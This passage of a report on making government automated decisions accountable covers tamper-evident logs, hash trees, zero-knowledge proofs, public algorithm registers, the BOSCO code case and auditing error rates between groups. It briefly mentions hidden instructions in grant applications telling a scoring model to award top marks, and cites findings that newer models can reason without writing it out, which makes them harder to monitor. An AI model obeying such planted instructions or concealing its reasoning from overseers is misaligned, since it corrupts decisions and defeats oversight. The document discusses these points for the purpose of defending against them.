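Six months is too short a time to keep records of most decisions about benefits. A court approved the latest Robodebt settlement 11 years after the first debts, and an agency that kept records only for the six-month minimum would have deleted the evidence by then. A retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should last at least until the person can no longer appeal or sue.

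Article 26 also requires the user to assign human oversight to competent people. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends evidence such as the reviewer's name, their authority to decide and what would trigger an intervention, noting that an organisation chart does not prove that oversight was assigned this way. These duties share the postponed deadline of December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed it, does not weaken the logging rules.

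### Making changes to the log detectable

A log is an ordinary computer file, so someone with enough access can rewrite it. *Accountable Algorithms* notes that intruders often do this to hide what they have done. Organisations commonly send their logs to a separate, restricted computer, but its administrators could still alter them. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect such changes, though it does not prevent them.

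The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. A file always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit in it gives a completely different one. With a secure function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the agency gives an auditor the hash of the claimant's record on 5 March, the auditor can tell if the agency later changes the bank balance in that record.

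The agency can link its records by including the previous hash in each new one. If H is the hash function and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the first three records, then:

- h₁ = H(r₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)

Changing the first record changes h₁, and therefore every later hash, so the latest hash is a fingerprint of the whole log. But an administrator could change the first record and recalculate the entire chain within seconds. The chain is useful only if someone outside the agency holds a recent hash to compare it with.

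A chain is also awkward for checking one person's record. To prove that the first of 5,000 records is in the log, the agency would have to hand over the other 4,999. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, it works as follows:

1. The agency hashes each record, giving a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes them in pairs, giving ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d).
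3. It hashes those two together. The result, H(ab, cd), is the root.
4. It deposits the root with an outside body, such as a court or the national audit office.

Suppose the claimant's record is the third. The agency gives it to her with two hashes, d and ab. She hashes her record to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd to get the root. If her result matches the deposited root, her record was in the log when the agency made the deposit, and nobody has changed it since.

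Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Twelve levels hold 2¹² = 4,096 records, which is too few for the 5,000 decisions. Thirteen levels hold 2¹³ = 8,192, and the agency can fill the 3,192 spare places with blanks. Proving that one of the 5,000 decisions is in the tree takes 13 hashes, or 416 bytes if each hash is 256 bits long. If the tree covered all 100,000 people, a proof would need only 17 hashes.

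The tree can prove that a record is in the log, but not that the log is complete. An agency could leave out an embarrassing decision and deposit a valid root for the rest. To guard against this, the agency can be required to print the record's hash in the decision letter, so that a claimant can ask for proof that her decision is in the tree. Auditors can also compare the number of stopped payments in the log with the number in the payment system.

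### Proving that one secret rule applied to everyone

An agency can also use a hash to fix a rule in advance without publishing it. A hash alone may not keep a short record secret, because an outsider could hash every likely version and look for a match. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it. The result is one kind of cryptographic commitment. Nobody can read the record from it, and the agency cannot change the record unnoticed.

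Kroll and colleagues propose that an agency publish a commitment to its decision rule before using it. If a court later orders disclosure, the agency hands over the rule and the random number used to make the commitment, and the court checks them against the commitment. An agency that had used a discriminatory rule could not pass off a neutral one as the original. If the agency lost the random number or refused to hand it over, a court could assume that the missing information would have counted against the agency, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

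A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. Suppose Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them in place, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, her friend is convinced that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

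For software, mathematics takes the place of the balls, and the agency can publish the proof as a file for anyone to check. *Accountable Algorithms* describes three commitments:

- A, to the decision rule
- B, to one person's data
- C, to the result in that person's case

The agency then proves that applying the rule in A to the data in B gives the result in C. If it uses the same A for all 100,000 people, the public can verify, without seeing the rule or anyone's data, that one fixed rule produced every result. The agency can also prove some facts about the rule, for example that a person's score would be the same if their recorded gender were different.

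The Dutch government could in principle have used such a proof to show which types of data SyRI's risk model used, without revealing the signs of fraud it looked for. But a rule can be unfair or unlawful even if it is applied to everyone. Robodebt's income averaging could have passed a test of consistent application. A general rule can even target an individual, for instance by adding points for a particular combination of postcode, gender and month of birth. Besides proving that it applied the rule consistently, an agency therefore has to prove something about what the rule contains.

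### Counting secret surveillance orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applies these tools to American court orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. Judges often seal these orders to avoid alerting suspects, and then forget to unseal them. The public has had to rely largely on the companies' own figures. Google, for example, reported 27,850 requests covering 57,392 accounts in 2016.

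The proposal uses a public ledger to which participants can add entries but from which nobody can remove them:

1. A judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to its response, with a proof that it supplied only the data that the order covered.
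4. The courts periodically publish national totals without revealing any judge's own figures.

In the simplest version of the last step, a judge who issued seven orders picks twelve random-looking numbers, some negative, that add up to seven, and sends one to each of twelve appeal courts. Each court adds up the numbers it has received from all the judges, and the sum of the twelve courts' results is the national total. No appeal court can work out how many orders a particular judge issued. Frankle and colleagues built working versions of the counting and proof systems and found them fast enough for the roughly 900 federal judges.

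The scheme could expose some real abuses. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under the proposal, the forged orders would have had no matching commitments from a judge. But Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot make a ledger match real events. If an agency and a company collude and post nothing, the ledger shows nothing wrong. Even a commitment can reveal information, because in an area with little crime, a new order from a local judge might alert a gang.

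A benefits agency seldom needs this much secrecy. It can usually publish how many people it flagged and tell each of them why.

### Proving which model ran

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for a public body that uses a language model to score grant applications but wants to keep the model and scoring guide secret, so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them. The design uses remote attestation, in which a computer's processor certifies which software it is running. According to Bicakci, zero-knowledge proofs still take too much computation to be practical for large language models.

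1. The funding body publishes a signed list of hashes that identify the approved model, scoring guide, instructions and supporting software.
2. When an application arrives, a program hashes the original file. It then removes hidden content, hashes the cleaned text and records anything suspicious, such as invisible instructions to award top marks.
3. The processor loads the model into a protected area of memory that the computer's operator cannot read. It hashes what it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
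4. The model scores the application, and software inside the protected area signs a bundle containing the scores, the hashes and the time.
5. The bundle goes into a log built on a hash tree, and a panel of people makes the funding decision.

An auditor can compare the signed hashes with the published list, and the original file with the one the applicant submitted. If everything matches, the approved model scored that application using the approved scoring guide, and nobody altered the scores afterwards.

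The scores may still be bad if the model is biased or the guide rewards the wrong qualities. The auditor also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and must separately check the cleaning program because it runs outside the protected area. Bicakci adds that a funding body has a conflict of interest if it controls the list of approved software, and would prefer an independent body to keep the list.

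A language model can give the same application different scores, so staff could also run it several times and log only the result they liked. To prevent this, the protected software would need to number every run, and auditors would need to check for missing numbers.

The design suits large, secret models. If an agency uses a small scoring model and keeps every version, an auditor can instead rerun the version used for the decision on the saved data.

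### What even a sound log can miss

Even a perfect log proves only that the system followed its rule, which may be biased or unlawful. Auditors can use the records to measure the rule's effects, which can help expose these problems, but someone still has to check whether the rule is lawful.

A log also contains only the events its designers chose to record. Hashing the log would not have revealed the searches that FBI employees ran through the unlogged filter. Auditors need to watch officials use the system and then check whether each action they saw appears in the log.

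A language model's written reasoning cannot fill such gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models can do more without writing out their steps and can better control what they write.

AI agents make complete records harder to keep because they divide a task among several programs, some of which may belong to other companies. Solozobov set out six types of information that a record should contain and assessed how well different systems could supply them. Agents could fully supply none of the six, while programs that follow written rules could fully supply five. The assessment was theoretical, used Solozobov's own scheme and did not test working systems. The problem probably matters most for agents that can act through many separate channels. An agency can reduce it by routing every action through a single program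 that the agency controls and that logs each action before allowing it.

### The privacy cost

Recording enough detail to help a claimant challenge a decision also creates a new store of sensitive data. The invented agency's log would hold financial information about 100,000 people and mark 5,000 of them as suspected of being overpaid, though 4,000 of them had not been. Another agency might want that list, just as Dutch police and prosecutors could ask for SyRI's risk reports.

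The personal data in the log is a reason to limit it, but not to do without it, since the people the data describes also need the evidence. The agency can avoid copying whole documents by storing a reference and a hash, provided it keeps the originals as long as it keeps the log. It can keep full records for flagged people and a random sample of the rest, and shorter records for everyone else. It should also bar staff from using the log for new investigations and record who reads it.

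The agency can largely reconcile deleting old records with keeping a log that nobody can change unnoticed. It encrypts each record with a separate key and builds the hash tree from the encrypted versions. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key, so nobody can read the record but the hashes still match the deposited root. The agency must also destroy any other copies and get legal advice on whether this counts as deletion.

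Detailed logs also track how staff work. The log in the example shows that officer 212 spent four minutes on the case, which could help a tribunal assess how carefully the officer looked at it. If managers ranked staff by these times, officers would have a reason to rush. If managers rewarded the number of documents opened, officers might open letters without reading them, and the log would become a less reliable record of what they had considered.

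## Publishing what systems exist and how they work

A public body can publish far more of a system's description than of its log of individual decisions, which is full of personal data and has to stay mostly confidential. The description need not contain personal data, and the body can publish it at several levels of detail, each useful to different readers.

| What the body publishes | What it contains | Who can use it | What readers still can't tell |
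|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry | The system's name, purpose, owner and role in decisions | Claimants, advice workers, journalists, members of parliament | Whether the description is accurate |
| Documentation | Impact assessment, decision rules, types of data, instructions to staff | Lawyers, campaigners, other agencies | Whether the system does what the documents describe |
| Test results | Error rates, overall and for different groups | Statisticians, equality bodies, parliamentary committees | Why the errors happen, or whether one person's result was right |
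| Source code | The instructions that programmers wrote | Programmers, expert witnesses | Whether the agency runs the same version |

Source code is most useful for programs that apply written rules, because the code contains the rules. For a machine-learning model, the code mainly describes how the model learned from past cases. What the model learned is stored separately as a set of numbers, which an outsider would need, along with realistic test cases, to find out how the model treats people.

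### Four public registers

A register is a public list of the automated systems a government uses. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems, making this its lowest-scoring indicator. The registers of Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and the US federal government are among the largest.

| Register | What an entry contains | Who or what can stay out | Entries |
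|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Owner, purpose, role in decisions, human oversight, technical details, risks | Police, local councils, bodies outside freedom of information law, tools not yet in a pilot | 125 (April 2026) |
| Netherlands | General information, responsible use (including legal basis and human involvement), how the system works, metadata | Any public body, because the standard is voluntary | More than 1,000 |
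| Canada | Purpose, users, status, capabilities, data sources, results, developer | Software that a department does not regard as AI | 409 (November 2025) |
| US | Purpose, stage of development, whether the use is high-impact and, if so, what safeguards it has | The Defense Department, intelligence agencies, most off-the-shelf products | 3,611 (2025) |

The totals are not comparable because the American and Canadian lists include many office tools that the British one leaves out. A large total also does not mean that a list is complete. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) warns that even the most developed register standards remain voluntary, although the *Global Index* describes the Dutch register as an inventory of all government algorithms.

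Britain has the clearest rules about which systems belong on a public list. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), central departments must publish an entry, using the ATRS form, for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting people. Tools that only score or sort cases can count, as can tools that summarise what people have submitted if officials base their decisions on the summary.

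That wording appears to cover the Home Office tool for summarising asylum interviews, which the Open Rights Group said had no entry in the register. In April 2026 a minister could not confirm that the Home Office would publish the tool's data protection impact assessment, according to Parallel Parliament. The rules do not cover police forces. The science and technology department (DSIT), which runs the register, said in its *Response* to a freedom of information request that forces had submitted only two entries.

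The British register was nearly empty until recently. In May 2025 it had 59 entries, 53 of them less than a year old, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). In November 2025 a minister told Parliament that there were "over 36", as Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) records. The lower figure suggests that the government had trouble keeping count.

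According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, departments then met a commitment to publish, by the end of 2025, every qualifying tool they had identified by March of that year. The commitment did not cover their associated public bodies, or tools that a department had failed to identify. A senior official in each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its entries, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) points out that nobody outside the organisation reviews or verifies them.

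A freedom of information request can expose some of the gaps. Someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions for a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the register. The department refused, citing an exemption for information that a body already intends to publish. Britain's information regulator, the ICO (2025), ruled that the exemption did not apply and gave the department 30 days to release the list. The ICO explained that the exemption requires a settled intention to publish before the request arrives.

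The forms cause other gaps. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records from 17 registers and similar lists, covering 72 countries. It sorts the questions on each form into 23 common topics and finds that registers rarely ask about appeals, risks, legal basis or outside evaluation, the topics a person would most need to challenge a decision. The paper also separates topics that a form never asks about from questions that an agency leaves blank. A government can add missing topics by changing the form, but someone has to press the agency to fill in the blanks. Adding questions without this follow-up may achieve little, since the longer forms often had many blanks.

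### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada released its first federal register in November 2025, and Das and colleagues read all 409 entries. They counted the answers to the form's fixed questions, then coded the written descriptions for what they disclosed about the software, the administrative process around it and the discretion left to officials. Their judgements about how departments describe their systems are more open to dispute than the counts, because one researcher did the initial coding and the team did not measure how often independent readers would agree.

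Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register. Of the systems listed, 44% were in development and 39% were in use. About 21% use personal information, but another 24% of the entries lack any description of the data used. Outside companies developed 38% of the systems, and Microsoft supplied 46 systems.

Most of the systems in the register are categorised as being for government employees. This category describes who operates a system, and the systems in it can also affect the public. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, for example, flags high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry discloses almost nothing about how officers interpret a flag, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag automatically leads to a search or is only one of many things officers consider.

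Many other entries describe expected gains in speed and efficiency but do not mention errors. Few describe how staff are trained to recognise a wrong result. This is partly because the form has questions about what a system can do and what results the department expects, but no separate question about accuracy or appeals. The study examined only descriptions of the systems, so an agency may have good safeguards that it did not mention.

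Few of the entries mention a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues also cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools in Canada had a publicly available government assessment. Not every tool needs an assessment, but the figure is low enough to justify asking departments about the rest.

The well-known program Chinook does not appear in the register under that name. Immigration officers have used it since 2018 to summarize visa applications, and lawyers have complained that it encourages generic refusals. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI, and that it makes no decisions. Even if that is accurate, a visa applicant still cares whether an officer read the whole file. A register that covered any software with a significant influence on decisions, as the British policy does, would avoid the argument over what counts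 as AI.

### Why published documents did not help visa applicants

Canada has published much more about another immigration system, which sorts temporary visa applications by complexity. In simple cases, the system can also find an applicant eligible without an officer's review, but an officer still screens the applicant for other problems, and only officers can refuse an application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents about this system with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

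The documents include an impact assessment, which puts the system at the second of Canada's four impact levels, and a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. The reviewers praised the model as easy to interpret. It is a decision tree, which classifies each application through a series of simple tests. The immigration department kept it rather than use a more complex model, partly because it is easier to explain.

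But the assessment gives little detail about which facts the model uses, what counts as a complex case or how sorting cases affects waiting times. Only 9 of the form's 65 questions about risk call for a long written answer. The department has not published the bias tests and audit records that the assessment refers to.

The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums in September 2025. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and three of these, with about 5% of the posts, were specifically about temporary visas. Applicants in those discussions wanted to know:

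- **how much money was enough.** One post described a traveller with C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, whom an officer had refused partly for insufficient funds.
- **how long they would wait.** Applicants saw the official estimate rise from about 210 days to more than 390, and compared it with one another's cases.
- **what might help.** Some asked whether holding an American visa would speed things up, or whether a family should apply together.

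None of the posts quoted in the study mentions the impact assessment. Applicants relied on refusal letters, official waiting times and other people's experiences. The assessment describes how the department tests and supervises a model, which matters to an auditor. It would not have told applicants what evidence officers expect or how long cases like theirs take, which they need to know when deciding, for example, whether to rebook a flight.

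The study cannot show how most applicants would react to better documents, because people who post on Reddit are not typical of all applicants and the researchers did not ask anyone to read the assessment. Many complaints were also about officers' refusals, which the software does not make. Even so, the department could answer several of the questions without revealing anything sensitive, for example by publishing typical waiting times for simple and complex cases.

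### Australia's disclosure duty

People are more likely to come across information about an automated system if the agency puts it somewhere they already look. A 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act will require most federal agencies and larger private companies to describe automated decisions in their privacy policies. It is due to take effect on 10 December 2026.

The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The organisation's privacy policy must set out:

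- the kinds of personal information the programs use
- the kinds of decision that programs make on their own
- the kinds of decision in which a program plays a substantial and direct part before a person decides

The definition does not depend on whether the software is AI, so it might well cover a program like Chinook. But the duty is to describe the kinds of decision and data involved, not how each program works. Under this law, the department behind Robodebt would probably have had to disclose that a program used tax office income figures to calculate debts, but not that it averaged them. Few people read privacy policies closely, and the duty does not entitle anyone to an explanation of their own case.

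### BOSCO and the right to read the code

The dispute over Spain's BOSCO program was about whether the public may see exactly how a program applies the law. The energy ministry built BOSCO to check who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for poorer households and some others. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program checks them against government records and returns an answer.

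Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had made an online tool to help people work out whether they were entitled to the discount. After hearing that people who seemed to qualify had been refused, it asked in 2018 for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code.

In 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the program's specification and test results, but let it withhold the code as intellectual property. Civio concluded from the documents that the program was wrongly refusing some people, including some who received widows' pensions. Documentation and test results can therefore be enough to expose a suspected error, but without the code Civio could not confirm how the program handled those cases.

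Civio sued and lost in 2021, and lost again on appeal in 2024. The courts accepted that intellectual property law protected the code and that releasing it could help attackers find weaknesses in a program connected to databases of personal information. They also reasoned that anyone refused the discount could challenge the refusal itself. That remedy is important, but it depends on each applicant noticing the mistake, and one household's successful appeal does not help others who were refused because of the same line of code.

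The Supreme Court reversed the result on 11 September 2025 and ordered the ministry to give Civio the code. It held that courts must weigh intellectual property against the right of access to public information, rather than let it override that right automatically. The government had written BOSCO to carry out a public function and was not selling it, so it had little commercial interest to protect. People with low incomes depended on the program's answer, which weighed in favor of disclosure.

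The court also doubted that secrecy was the best protection against attackers. Outside experts who can read code can find its weaknesses and report them, and a well-designed system should stay secure even when people know how it works. The argument is sound as a general principle, but it is less reassuring for an agency whose old program has known flaws. Such an agency has good reason to fix them, and to remove any passwords, before releasing the code.

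The ruling does not require every public body in Spain to publish all its code. The state had built BOSCO itself, and the system applied eligibility rules that were already public. A court could decide differently about a fraud model bought from a private company.

### Will people game the system?

The most common objection to disclosure is that people will learn to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as behaviour that gets someone a favourable result they do not deserve. A claimant who learns which document is missing and sends it in is not gaming the system, and an agency should want her to do it.

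Whether publication makes cheating easier depends largely on what the system measures. Nobody can change their age or last year's tax record after reading about a model. People can change other facts, such as whether they have a job, but someone who really takes a job changes what they are entitled to without deceiving anyone. Lying about a fact will not help much if the agency checks it against a reliable source. BOSCO's main criteria were of this kind.

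The objection is much stronger for details that people can easily change without affecting what they are entitled to, such as the hour they apply or the wording they use on a form. Suppose a fraud model gives a higher risk score to claims made at three in the morning. If the agency publishes this, fraudsters will apply at noon, while honest night-shift workers who never read about the model will still get the higher score. The agency has a good reason to keep the signal secret from the public, but it should also ask whether such an easily avoided signal is worth the harm to honest people.

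Even then, the agency need not follow the Dutch government, which kept everything about SyRI's risk model secret. British policy is more sensible, at least on paper. It tells departments to describe a sensitive item more broadly, such as by naming the type of data instead of the exact source, and recommends giving a reason for any answer they leave out. They should omit the whole entry only in the rare cases where they could not even confirm that the tool exists.

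People adapt their behaviour even when a system's workings are secret. The visa applicants on Reddit exchanged theories about bank balances and travel plans, and Das, Tamura and colleagues suggest that such guesswork can encourage people to misrepresent their circumstances. That makes more checking necessary and could slow later applications.

### Trade secrets, and access without publication

Suppliers have a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying their work, but most of the information the public needs would not help a competitor. A register entry describes what an agency uses a product for, and an error rate shows how well the product works there. The UK government tells departments that companies selling tools for decisions about the public "should be comfortable" with this level of transparency, and that the invitation to tender should make this expectation clear. It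 also warns that applying the commercial exemption too broadly would undermine the register.

Cofone and Strandburg add that an agency's objections to disclosure shouldn't be taken at face value, because the agency acts on the public's behalf but also has its own interests, such as saving money or avoiding embarrassment. Keeping a fraud model secret can stop cheats from gaming it, but it can also hide a bad model from critics, and outsiders can't tell which is happening from the agency's explanation alone.

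One solution is for an agency to start by publishing how often its system is wrong, in which direction, and for which groups. It can do this without revealing a trade secret or telling anyone how to cheat. If the errors fall heavily on one group, or mostly favour the agency, the agency should have to justify them or disclose more. This puts the burden of explanation on the agency, which has the information. The approach works only if the published error rates are reliable, but it also gives the agency an incentive to choose a test that makes its system look more accurate.

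Information that is too sensitive to publish may still be safe to show to an auditor. An agency could divide the information about a fraud model like this:

| Information | Public | Auditor or court |
|---|---|---|
| That the model exists, and what happens after a flag | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data used | Yes | Yes, with exact sources |
| Error rates by group | Yes | Yes, with the underlying cases |
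| Signals that people could easily avoid, and the threshold | No | Yes |
| A supplier's code and trained model | Usually not | Yes, under a duty of confidence |
| Passwords and unfixed security flaws | No | Only if the examination requires it |

Giving an auditor confidential access to a system is a substitute for publication only if the public learns something from it. When Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority inspected classified material about the benefit advances model, it could at least announce that the model did not use nationality. An auditor should also publish which version of the system it examined, which tests it ran and what it was not allowed to see.

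### Who makes use of what is published

Listing a system on a register helps people scrutinise it even if they don't understand its code. A journalist can ask for its test results, a lawyer can look for its legal basis, and a member of parliament can question the minister. Officials preparing the entry may also notice that they can't answer one of the register's questions.

The public cannot use the register to find systems that an agency has left off it. In Britain, campaigners found many such systems before the government listed them. Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) began with 41 tools in February 2023 and had 55 by that October, while the official register still had only six entries in the spring of 2024. According to Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*, outsiders have uncovered most government uses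 of AI through laborious research, including freedom of information requests.

Usually only an auditor with access to the system can check whether an entry is true, and it can take a regulator or a court to make an unwilling agency disclose more. Civio needed seven years to win access to BOSCO's code, while households continued to apply for the discount. A legal duty to publish, enforced by a regulator, would spare most applicants and campaigners that kind of dispute.

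Public Law Project also wants agencies to tell people about the register before they apply, and to state in the decision letter that software contributed to the decision. A link in the letter would cost almost nothing and take claimants to the system's entry while they still had time to appeal.

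## Auditing a system's results

A register entry describes how a public body believes its system works. An audit of results checks that belief against what the system did in real cases. The procedure is much the same for a simple savings rule and a machine-learning model:

1. State the legal and performance criteria.
2. Obtain case data, including cases in which the system did nothing.
3. Measure how often the system is wrong, in both directions.
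4. Compare the errors between groups of people.
5. Trace the causes through the whole process, including the staff and data around the software.
6. Repeat the audit when the system or its surroundings change.

The criteria come first because an agency that chooses its measures after seeing the results can usually find one that its system passes.

### Criteria and case data

Some criteria come from the law, such as paying the amount the statute sets and not discriminating. The agency has to set others itself, such as the largest share of correctly paid people it is willing to flag.

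An audit also needs to define what counts as an error. When claimants misreport income from another benefit, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sometimes records the overpayment as the claimant's error. The National Audit Office thinks it should count as official error, because DWP already has records of the other benefits the person receives. A model trained on overpayments labelled DWP's way could learn to flag claimants who resemble the victims of DWP's own mistakes.

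The criteria should also cover payments that are too low. DWP estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion in 2025-26, and that claimants missed out on £3.7 billion because of their own mistakes. A fraud model is not designed to find these claimants, so an auditor who counts only overpayments will miss them too.

To compare groups, the auditor needs to know who belongs to each one. DWP relies on optional equality questions and tests a characteristic only if at least 70% of the people its advances model referred gave a usable answer. The rule is statistically sensible, because people who answer may differ from those who don't, but it means that an agency with poor data never has to run the test. One solution is to survey a random sample of claimants again and keep their answers from caseworkers.

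### Overpayments that nobody found

Officials at the hypothetical benefits agency check all 5,000 flags, so they can easily learn that 4,000 were wrong. The 1,000 overpayments the system missed are harder to count, because they went to people among the 95,000 whom nobody checked.

The auditor can estimate how many overpayments the system missed by examining a random sample of 1,000 unflagged people. If the agency had overpaid 1% of the unflagged people, the sample would contain about 10 overpayments, each representing 95 in the full group. But the count would vary by chance. About 95% of samples would contain between 4 and 17 overpayments, so the estimate of the total missed could range from roughly 400 to 1,600.

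At the low end of that range, the system finds 71% of all overpayments, and at the high end it finds only 38%. A sample four times as large would halve the range, but the agency would have to check 3,000 more people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The agency can reduce the burden by first checking records it already holds and contacting people only when those records are not enough to decide the case.

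DWP already samples at random to produce its annual fraud and error statistics. It measures five or six benefits each year, and for the rest it uses older rates or rates from similar benefits. It also sends caseworkers a random sample of the requests for advances that its model rates as low risk. DWP combines these "in equal proportions" with a sample of high-risk requests, and finds the model 2.9 times as effective as the combined sample. The phrase presumably means that DWP samples both kinds at the same rate, because the ratio could not exceed 2 if half of the combined sample were high-risk requests. DWP published the ratio but not the two fraud rates behind it, so readers cannot tell how much fraud the model misses.

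Records of past investigations are a poor substitute for a random sample. Suppose that 20,000 of the invented agency's recipients belong to Group A and 80,000 to Group B, and that the agency overpays 2% of each. In the past, it investigated one in five people in Group A but only one in twenty in Group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Overpaid | 400 | 1,600 |
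| Investigated | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Overpayments on record | 80 | 80 |
| Overpayments on record, as a share of recipients | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Group A appears to have four times the overpayment rate of Group B, though the true rates are equal. A model that treated everyone without a recorded overpayment as correctly paid would learn to flag Group A more often, and investigating those flags would add more recorded overpayments for Group A. Dividing each group's recorded overpayments by its number of investigations would correct the rates in this example, but only because the agency picked people within each group at random, whereas real investigators pick cases that look suspicious to them.

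### Comparing false positives

Suppose the auditor now looks at the people whom the agency paid correctly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly paid | 19,600 | 78,400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,568 | 2,432 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 8% | 3.1% |

The system is about 2.6 times as likely to flag a correctly paid person in Group A as one in Group B. Raw counts would hide this, because most of the false positives are in the larger group. With numbers this large, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. It could be one if Group A had only 50 correctly paid people and the system had flagged four of them, which is also 8%.

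Auditors often express such comparisons as a disparate impact ratio, which is one group's rate divided by a reference group's rate. American employment guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, a test known as the four-fifths rule. The rule was written for good outcomes, such as getting a job. For a bad outcome, such as being flagged, a high ratio is a warning sign. DWP calls any ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 "notable".

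The invented system fails this test badly, but the agency could make it pass by comparing the shares of people who were not flagged. Among correctly paid people, 92% in Group A and 96.9% in Group B received no flag, which gives a ratio of 0.95. Auditors should therefore publish the rates as well as the ratio. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and Galdón-Clavell notes that EU and Spanish law contain no equivalent number.

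The ratio of 2.6 shows that the system's mistakes fall more heavily on Group A, but not that the system uses group membership or that anyone intended the result. British and EU law distinguish direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage and the body using the rule cannot justify it. If the law protects Group A, the ratio is good evidence of a disadvantage. The agency would then have to show that its method was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

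DWP made this kind of argument for Targeted Case Review, its programme of checks on existing Universal Credit claims. Its equality analysis of October 2024 found that people with certain protected characteristics were overrepresented among those selected. According to the National Audit Office, DWP considered this justified because targeting raised the share of claims found to be wrong by about 12 percentage points. The legal justification depends on that figure, so an auditor would want to see the comparison behind it, especially because the reviews found errors less often than DWP's random sample did.

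### Tracing the cause

To find out why Group A fares worse, the auditor can divide the correctly paid people by other features of their claims. Suppose the results by type of earnings are as follows:

| Wrongly flagged | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 1,372 of 9,800 (14%) | 1,008 of 7,200 (14%) |
| Steady or no earnings | 196 of 9,800 (2%) | 1,424 of 71,200 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,568 of 19,600 (8%) | 2,432 of 78,400 (3.1%) |

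Within each type of earnings, the two groups have the same error rate. The gap arises because the system handles irregular earnings badly, and half of Group A has irregular earnings, compared with 9% of Group B.

This explains the disparity but doesn't excuse it, because people in Group A still face the extra checks. If the agency obtained better earnings data and cut the 14% error rate to 2%, false positives would fall from 4,000 to 1,960, and the gap would close without the agency having to adjust anyone's score by group.

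The cause may also be outside the software. Staff might clear one group's flags more slowly, or another agency might supply data that does not suit the purpose. In *Data Patching*, Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had trouble using one institution's records at another. Often both institutions had followed their own rules, so auditing each one separately could have missed the failure. Robodebt had a similar mismatch because it applied the tax office's income figures to a fortnightly benefit.

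### Barcelona's employment agency

Dividing the results made the gap disappear in the invented system, but at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, it exposed gaps hidden in the overall result. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
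3. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms and filters.
4. A commercial platform, TalentClue, searches the candidates.
5. The platform returns a list of profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides.

Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the share of candidates who reached a shortlist varied with the type of job:

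| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

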